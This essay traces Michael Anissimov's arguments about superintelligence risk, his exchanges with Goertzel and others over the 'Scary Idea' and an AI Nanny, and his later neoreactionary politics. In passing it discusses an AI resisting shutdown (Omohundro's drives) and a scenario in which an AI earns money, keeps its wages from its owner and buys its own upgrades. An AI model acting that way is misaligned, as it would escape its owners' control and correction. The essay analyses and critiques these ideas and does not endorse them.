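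In the comments on World of Weird Things, someone whom Fish addressed as Michael, evidently Anissimov, asked whether AIs would never surpass people in a general sense, "not in a million years". Fish would not answer until he knew how the machine worked and what its original goal was. They made no progress because Anissimov was asking what is possible, while Fish was asking what anyone knew how to build. But Anissimov had to show more than that superintelligence was possible, because a machine that might arrive in a million years is not humanity's biggest threat.

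Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, made a more careful objection in a comment on IEET's copy of Munkittrick's article. He wrote that designers choose an AI's motives, and that only a very foolish designer would install a random or unstable drive. He said Anissimov had predicted what an AI would do without describing the mechanism that would cause that behavior. Loosemore also argued that Omohundro's drives would not appear in a large class of designs, including his own, and denied that the mechanisms behind fairness and decency were extremely complex.

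Another commenter replied that the two men mostly agreed. Both thought a superhuman AI would need suitable motives, but they differed over how hard it would be to supply them and how many developers would make the effort. That is fair, but there is now a better answer to Loosemore's objection. Today's developers find their systems by search and install no separate motives they could inspect, so they have to infer a system's motives from its behavior. His objection would work for a highly capable AI with a readable motivation mechanism, if someone built one.

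A third commenter expected the market to solve the problem, because nobody would want a product that disregarded human life. The commenter also thought that companies, armies and universities would develop at least a hundred different AIs within ten years of the first success, and that none could dominate. The reply was that many people are pleasant when it suits them, so a pleasant product may not have good motives. A few AIs built to protect people would also not be enough if most of the others were indifferent. Competition makes a single ruler less likely, but it protects people only if some of the competitors care about them.

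### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Another AI developer, Ben Goertzel, had already objected in an essay published on October 29, 2010, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET also carried. Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The institute had helped to fund OpenCog's start in 2008 and had given him the title of Director of Research, and he was still an adviser. He enjoyed the Summits and agreed that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity.

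Goertzel rejected the claim, which he called the Scary Idea, that building advanced AGI without a design proved safe would very probably end the human race. After he wrote about OpenCog on his blog, people influenced by the institute had flooded the comments, and one had compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the idea, so he constructed one from four premises.

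| Premise Goertzel attributed to the institute | His response |
|---|---|
| A random mind from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could rapidly lose respect for them. | Doubtful, because human values have kept changing, take many forms and seem fairly robust. |
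| Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that level will be gradual. |
| A hard takeoff will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design. | Unknown, because the odds depend on features that people will discover by experimenting with early AGIs. |

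Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. But when the premises are only probable, the conclusion can be less likely than either of them. Suppose a hard takeoff has an 80 percent chance of happening, and a hard takeoff without a proof has an 80 percent chance of ending in extinction. Nobody had good evidence for either number, but together they give a 64 percent chance of extinction. That is appalling, but well short of "bound to kill everybody", as Goertzel paraphrased the institute's message. The total risk would be higher, because a slow rise could also end badly.

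The premise about random minds is weaker than he allowed, because no developer picks a mind at random. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter also thought he had misstated the premise about fragile values. The main worry was that programmers would underestimate how complicated human values are and so fail to give an AGI roughly those values in the first place. Goertzel's evidence that human values survive change among humans does not address this worry.

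Another commenter defended his hope about empathy, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent AGI would see more to gain from endless cooperation with people than from destroying them. A related principle in economics, comparative advantage, holds that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with others. Vladimir Nesov replied that the principle compares trading with people to ignoring them, whereas a superintelligence might also be able to convert them, or the matter they are made of, into something more productive. Nesov's reply defeats the idea that intelligence guarantees cooperation, but it does not rule out an AI that values people for their own sake.

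Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would apply to a real machine only if current physics was right, and everyday ideas of safety are too vague to state as a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. His own theoretical design, GOLEM, might permit a proof but would need far too much computing power to be practical. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) kept this view and looked for ways to make a Friendly outcome significantly more likely without guaranteeing it.

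Goertzel wanted developers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, instead of waiting for a proof. Researchers would study the ethics and intelligence of these AGIs and work toward a theory of both. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and prevent technological disasters. He thought delay would also harm people, because advanced AGI could cure diseases. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about hard takeoffs.

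Someone who believed the Scary Idea could not accept this plan, because one of the early systems might take off before anyone learned enough. On LessWrong, some commenters thought even a test run could be too dangerous, while others thought it absurd to trust a program that nobody had tested. One commenter argued that too little rigor ensures disaster, but too much lets a less careful project finish first.

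AI developers have since followed the first part of Goertzel's plan fairly closely. They have built systems that talk, write software and help scientists, and no hard takeoff has killed anyone. Researchers also run the kind of experiment he wanted, testing such systems for dangerous behavior. The last part of the plan, pausing if the experiments went badly, is much weaker. Goertzel wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily, so it is hard to see how it would choose to pause.

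His complaint about the missing argument also persisted. When LessWrong readers asked for a single clear statement of the case, others offered a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky and a collection of blog posts. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong post from that November, objected that the institute gave probability estimates without showing how it had reached them. It quoted Anissimov's advice to a mailing list in July: "Stop taking the numbers so damn seriously". He wanted people to think in terms of subjective probability distributions, which express a range of personal belief. That is sensible when evidence is scarce, but it gives someone with different beliefs no reason to change them. The Uncertain Future, the website he had announced in 2009, at least made people state the guesses behind their conclusions.

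### The interview and the AI Nanny

Anissimov does not appear to have published a reply to Goertzel's essay. The closest thing to one is "Mitigating the Risks of Artificial Superintelligence", an interview that Goertzel conducted with him for H+ Magazine in April 2011. Goertzel (2013) reprinted it in *Between Ape and Artilect* and explained that he produced such interviews by emailing questions, responding to the answers and editing the exchange into a dialogue.

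LessWrong readers discussed the interview in *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*, and not all of them took the institute's side. Anissimov had said that people wrongly regard humanity as the best possible level of intelligence, and blamed "brainwashing from Judeo-Christian theological ideas". One reader objected that this was not a standard part of Jewish or Christian theology. Another cited the verse in Genesis in which God makes mankind in his own image, but both religions also have angels, who are in some ways superior to humans.

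Anissimov had gone on to say that humans are "among the stupidest possible species smart enough to launch a civilization". The same reader asked how he could know this from a single example. A defender pointed out that *Homo erectus* and several other human species had failed to launch one, which is relevant evidence. Another argument for Anissimov's view is that culture develops much faster than brains evolve, so the first species intelligent enough for civilization would build one before it became much more intelligent. But Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Anissimov claimed more than the evidence supports, and more than his warning needed. The warning requires only that minds much better than human ones are possible, which could be true even if humans were far above the minimum.

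He also understated his case. He asked whether Goertzel would rather base an AI on Hitler or Gandhi, and a reader replied that an AI like Hitler was "not such a bad failure as things go". The worst case would be more like Cthulhu, the alien monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Anissimov's question suggested that the danger was an evil human personality, but his January post had warned about a mind with no human concerns.

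The two men also disagreed about the AI Nanny. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, described it as an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. It would prevent a Singularity forever, or delay one until people understood how to bring it about safely. In the interview, Goertzel was sure he could design one that worked properly. Anissimov challenged his confidence, and the LessWrong reader thought Anissimov was right to. But the reader agreed with Goertzel that building a nanny would probably take less understanding than building a full Friendly AI, whose goals must stay stable while it rewrites itself.

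In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) suggested that some form of AI nanny might be humanity's best path forward. Althaus (2011) shared the essay on LessWrong in *LINK*, where Nesov replied that a nanny seemed even harder to build than Friendly AI, because most of the usual difficulties still applied and the designers would also have to get one specific wish right.

Anissimov was in an awkward position to object to machine guardians, since in 2004 he had looked to a benevolent superintelligence to manage every other danger, but his doubt about this one was reasonable. A nanny would have to be powerful enough to find and stop every rival project in the world, so an error in its goals could harm everyone, even if it were only slightly more intelligent than its makers. It would also have to give up that power at the right time, and by Omohundro's argument, an AI with a job to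 do will resist being switched off. Limiting its intelligence and preventing it from rewriting itself might make the nanny easier to design, but its designers would still have to get its goals right before they turned it on.

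## After the institute: neoreaction and a book on superintelligence, 2013 onward

Anissimov left the institute in January 2013, and neither he nor the institute appears to have given a public reason. An editor of LessWrong's wiki later put the description of his job in the past tense, without adding a date or an explanation. At the end of February, MIRI (2013) confirmed its shift away from "movement-building", but the timing alone doesn't show why he left.

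By May he was writing for More Right, a group blog devoted to neoreaction, an online political movement that rejects democracy and equality in favor of hierarchy or monarchy. The programmer Curtis Yarvin started the movement in 2007 with a blog under the name Mencius Moldbug. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* divides it into religious traditionalists, white nationalists and people who want technology and commerce to rule. It adds that anyone who wants to preserve white racial purity will eventually fall out with futurists who want to turn people into a new species. Anissimov was one of those futurists, and both transhumanists and reactionaries were asking him how his views fit together.

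### More Right

The blog's name is a play on Less Wrong. Its founders said the blog grew out of letters "among like minded people in late 2012", when Anissimov still worked for the institute, but they didn't name the correspondents. They wrote that they had started with research on the failings of human reasoning and ended up reading "serious 19th century gentlemen denouncing democracy". James Goulding contributed four posts and then moved them to his own blog. Another contributor, Samo Burja, wrote in a 2013 post reprinted in the e-book *Neoreactionary Canon* that the group had chosen intellectual progress over popularity, and that its weekly Skype meetings had been worth his effort several times over.

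In *More Right launched*, a LessWrong discussion, some readers were relieved that arguments about race and seduction might move elsewhere. Others objected that More Right allowed comments only in one open thread a month. Critics had to send an email, which the editors might publish. One reader predicted that this small inconvenience would put off most people with something useful to say.

One example was a reader in Russia who wanted to answer an offhand remark by "Mike", evidently Anissimov, that presented Vladimir Putin as a successful and efficient authoritarian ruler. The reader described a bureaucracy paralyzed by corruption, a barely functional public sector and growing anger over inequality, but didn't think the complaint was worth an email, so More Right missed a first-hand account of life under Putin's government.

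### Nanotechnology and the case for an elite

Anissimov explained his conversion to neoreaction in "Reconciling Transhumanism and Neoreaction", dated May 23, 2013, which also appears in the *Neoreactionary Canon*. He credited "gentle reactionary nudging" from Yarvin and his own long-standing worry about molecular nanotechnology.

Anissimov argued that a country with nanofactories would easily defeat one without them, so every country would have to adopt the technology or become irrelevant. People would then use it to enhance themselves. A government might try to limit enhancement to soldiers, but a rival whose civilians had become hundreds of times more productive would soon overtake it. He concluded that only a global totalitarian regime or a nuclear war could prevent widespread enhancement.

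He feared what ordinary people would do with such machines. He imagined untraceable robot mosquitoes that assassinate people, gangsters with artificial muscles, and basement centrifuges for enriching uranium. He proposed keeping the technology in the hands of a small elite, raised from childhood for the responsibility. He would rather risk misuse by a thousand leaders than accept the near certainty that some of a billion people would misuse it.

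The arithmetic gives him some support. If each of a billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 percent. A thousand leaders would be as dangerous as a group only if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, a million times that of an ordinary person. But that figure isn't outlandish for people who command a state. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each caused millions of deaths, and the twentieth century had only a few thousand national leaders. Anissimov could reply that nobody had raised those three to rule, so his argument depends heavily on whether upbringing works as well as he hoped.

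His own argument about competition is a bigger problem for him. If a country that limits enhancement to soldiers falls behind, a country that limits nanofactories to an elite should fall behind too. The restriction could last only if every major power adopted it, and a king could no more force other countries to adopt it than a president could.

Anissimov did partly recognize the need for international arms control, which doesn't require a monarchy. He praised *Military Nanotechnology*, a book that proposes banning combat robots smaller than about 20 to 50 centimeters, and thought enforcing such a ban would justify some loss of privacy. This was a real change from 2004, when he dismissed every remedy except a benevolent superintelligence as too slow and too prone to human error.

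He said his main personal motive was to avoid living through a global war fought with nanotechnology. He argued that hereditary rulers, who are often related to one another, fight limited wars over tangible assets and rarely wage total war. Yet three weeks earlier he had written that monarchies "seem the most excited about expansion". He also wrote in his 2015 book, as quoted in SydneyTrads' *Quote of the Week*, that monarchy was the dominant form of government in continental Europe until 1918. The First World War therefore began under the system he recommended, and the British, German and Russian monarchs were cousins.

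He expected molecular manufacturing around 2060, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and admitted that the date was arbitrary. On a bell curve, that implies just over a 1 percent chance of it existing by the end of 2026. The absence of nanofactories so far is therefore no evidence against his forecast, but it doesn't support his argument that politics should be reorganized around them.

### The case against democracy

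Anissimov set out his politics at greater length in *A Critique of Democracy: A Guide for Neoreactionaries* (2015), a book of about 130 pages. He judged governments by things like low crime, competent officials, stability and personal freedom, and conceded that no scientific measure captures all of them. By that standard, he considered democracy "actually among the worst" forms of government.

The central argument, which he took largely from the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, is that a king has more reason than an elected politician to look after the state. The politician controls it for a few years without owning it, and so gains by spending now and leaving the debts to someone else. A king owns the state and expects to leave it to an heir. Anissimov added that voters' mistakes reinforce one another instead of canceling out, that elections reward demagogues, and that Westerners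 defend democracy much as believers defend a religion. He conceded that democracy had worked well in Switzerland for a long time.

Anissimov wanted a small but strong government under a king, supported by an aristocracy. Titled families would pay no land tax but would have to keep part of their wealth in the country. The king would "bully and force" the rich to invest at home. Anissimov rejected serfdom because he thought people should be free to leave a badly run estate. He also believed that a country should favor particular ethnic and cultural groups. He said, for example, that the United States could limit or stop immigration from India because the country is more closely associated with white Anglo-Saxon Protestants.

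Zoda (2021), in *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere*, calls neoreaction an explicitly accelerationist project, whose supporters see the market as a force that drives human evolution. That description fits Anissimov far less than it fits the philosopher Nick Land, whose 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" gave the movement its other name. Anissimov wanted capitalism "kept on a leash" and the most powerful technology under guard.

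The argument about incentives is the best part of his case, because short terms in office can encourage short-term policies. But owners look after what they value, and a king may care more about his family's hold on power than about his subjects. An heir can also be incompetent, and nobody can vote him out. Anissimov had admitted in 2013 that monarchy offers "the greatest variance in outcomes" of the systems he compared. It is odd for someone worried about existential risk to accept high variance, because no amount of good rule can make up for human extinction.

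### TechCrunch, Yudkowsky and Alexander

Neoreaction reached a larger audience on November 22, 2013, when TechCrunch published Klint Finley's article "Geeks for Monarchy". Finley quoted Anissimov's claim that aristocracies have fewer recessions and less debt than "demotist" systems, which rule in the people's name, such as democracy and communism. Finley pointed out that Anissimov had been media director of an institute that Peter Thiel supported, but said he wasn't suggesting a conspiracy. He called pure neoreaction "an extreme minority position".

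Finley also mentioned that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on Less Wrong, but Yudkowsky publicly rejected any link. In *Reliable Sources*, the blogger tracingwoodgrains later accused a Wikipedia administrator of using Finley's single sentence to tie the Less Wrong community to neoreaction in the public's mind. One reader replied that the essay understated the connection, and cited a recent conference where Yarvin had held an afterparty. Anissimov's old job is weak evidence for or against such a link, because his known neoreactionary writing dates from after he left and the most thorough attack on it came from someone in the Less Wrong community.

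That critic was the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. His *Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) is a rebuttal of about 30,000 words, aimed mainly at Yarvin and Anissimov. He complained that some reactionaries wanted a feudal monarchy, others an absolute one and others a state run like a corporation, and that some switched between them without noticing. Anissimov's later book is partly open to this complaint, since it combines Hoppe's privately owned state with a landed aristocracy.

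Alexander also disputed the claim that monarchies are stable. He imagined that Elizabeth I, whose family faced six rebellions in two generations, would think it a miracle for Britain to go three hundred years without a civil war outside its colonies. He slightly overstated the peace, because there were risings in Britain in 1715 and 1745. But those were also disputes over who should be king, since the rebels wanted to put a rival royal family back on the throne.

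Anissimov replied to Alexander's criticisms, and Alexander separately answered Anissimov's post "Empirical Claims of Neoreaction". Despite this exchange, Anissimov wrote in 2015 that "actual intellectual arguments" for democracy over private government "are not really forwarded". He knew such arguments existed, though he could reasonably have called them bad.

Ten years after the FAQ, Alexander called the movement "stillborn" in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* He thought it had consisted of a few hundred people online, and that it had bet on rule by elites just before conservatives turned to populism. In his view, Putin's invasion of Ukraine had also discredited the idea of the competent autocrat. He admitted that a few good years for autocracies could make the question look open again.

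### Whose values would an AI serve?

In his May 23 essay, Anissimov suggested why more transhumanists weren't reactionaries. Either they hadn't read enough about molecular manufacturing, or they "mistakenly think" that Friendly AI or a Kurzweil-style Singularity will arrive in time to rescue everyone. He disputed the timing of Friendly AI but didn't say it was impossible or undesirable.

His forecast had changed considerably. In "Transhumanism and Palingenesis", from May 1, he compared the speed of human invention with that of evolution. By his figures, leafcutter ants took 40 million years to develop farming and people took 5,000, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. For flight he put the ratio at about 100,000 to 1. Evolution needed some 10 million years to produce general intelligence in human ancestors, so at the ratio for flight, engineers would need about 100 years to do the same. Counting from the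 first attempts in 1956, he arrived at 2056.

The ratio for farming would have given 1,250 years and a date of 3206. Anissimov considered a similar ratio, 10,000 to 1, and dismissed the resulting thousand years as "a bit of a long estimate". Given the progress since, he was right to dismiss it, but the method provides no basis for choosing a ratio. In 2004 he had expected superintelligence to be feasible by 2024. If general AI and nanofactories were both due around 2060, people could no longer count on AI to protect them from nanofactories, and it made more sense to worry about human government.

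He then considered which political system would gain if a small group got hold of AI or another "miracle technology" first. He estimated how many people live under each system, scored each system's technological strength per person, and said he was multiplying the two.

| System | People (billions) | Points per person | His probability | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 2.6 | 10 | 71% | 78% |
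| Strong central rulers | 3.0 | 1 | 7% | 9% |
| Communism | 1.4 | 3 | 22% | 13% |

His percentages are just the points divided by their total of 14, so he evidently left the populations out. He described the numbers as rough, and the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion that democracies were the most likely winners. Correcting it otherwise changes little, except that communism's lead over strong rulers shrinks from a factor of three to less than one and a half.

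He expected victorious democracies to invade other countries more often and install elected governments, though they might also help the poor. Communism worried him most, because communist regimes had killed at least 85 million people. He was more hopeful about monarchies and wrote that none had committed genocide against its own core ethnic group. But the victims of genocide usually belong to other groups. Germany was a monarchy when its troops killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people in southwest Africa between 1904 and 1908. If one king had a technology that let him dominate the world, most of humanity would be outside his core ethnic group.

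The essay also treats AI as a tool that magnifies its owners' politics. Anissimov had warned in January 2011 that an AGI could kill everyone by accident, including its builders. If so, the builders' politics matter only after they have learned to control it, and he didn't explain how a king or an elite would do that any better than a democracy.

His attention had therefore moved from an AI's goals to its owners, but there is too little evidence to say he changed his mind about what those goals should be. The opening chapter and conclusion of *A Critique of Democracy* don't mention AI. In another passage that SydneyTrads reproduces, he wrote that people really value "concrete things: people, places, cultures" more than abstractions. Someone who believed this might want a superintelligence to be loyal to one nation instead of to humanity, but he doesn't appear to have drawn that conclusion.

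### AIs that earn their own upgrades

Anissimov kept writing about AI, and his chapter "Threshold Leaps in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" appeared in 2014 in *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection mostly about copying human minds into computers. In his scenario, AIs sell their labor over the internet and spend the money on better software and hardware, which lets them earn more and buy further upgrades. The scenario answers Munkittrick's objection about physical power.

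To illustrate the process with invented numbers, suppose an AI runs on a machine that costs $30,000 and earns $15 an hour after paying for electricity. It can afford a second machine after 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. With two machines, it can afford a third in another six weeks, and with three, it can afford a fourth in another four. An upgrade that doubled the AI's hourly profit would halve all of these times.

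But the AI would soon run short of customers. Thousands of copies offering the same service would drive down its price, and so would competing AIs. The AI would also have to keep its wages, which would normally go to its owner. These obstacles could slow the process greatly, but they wouldn't prevent an AI from earning enough to hire people or rent more computers.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called the scenario "detailed and plausible" but asked how far anyone can trust that the future will resemble such speculations. The reviewer then turned to another chapter, by Stuart Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, on how well past predictions about AI have turned out. The reviewer's doubt is a good reason to distrust any particular growth rate, but a weaker reason to doubt the basic mechanism, because people already earn a living online without meeting their employers.

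### *Our Accelerating Future*

In 2015 Anissimov also published *Our Accelerating Future*, a collection of short articles on the Singularity, AI, nanotechnology and human enhancement. 33rd Square's announcement that August, also titled *Our Accelerating Future* (2015), quoted his definition: "The Singularity is smarter-than-human intelligence. That's it. Nothing else." He was willing to add a footnote that such an intelligence would probably improve itself further.

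Anissimov had defended the same definition against Kurzweil's in 2008. He now said he preferred it because it was the original and "easiest to defend". It is easy to defend because it contains no date and no claim about whether the outcome will be good. Anyone arguing that the Singularity is close or dangerous therefore needs a separate argument.

The book covers the motives of AIs and what will make them friends or enemies, which suggests that he still thought an AI's goals mattered. It also discusses the most exciting enhancements and the top transhumanist technologies, the subjects of his old top-ten lists, and whether AIs or enhanced humans will reach superintelligence first. The announcement calls enhancement the most important use of nanotechnology and the most important step toward the Singularity. In 2008 he had told Jones that nanotechnology and runaway intelligence enhancement were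 entirely distinct, but by 2013 he believed only molecular manufacturing could make artificial body parts good enough for people to want.

The announcement puts the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence "within the next century", a more cautious forecast than the two decades Anissimov had allowed in 2004. Its biography of him lists his work for the institute, the Summits and Kurzweil Technologies, but leaves out More Right and the book against democracy he had published the same year.

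He seems to have made no later statement about superintelligence that attracted much notice, so it is unclear what he thinks of the AI systems built since 2015. The political views described here are those he published between 2013 and 2015, and he may have changed them since.
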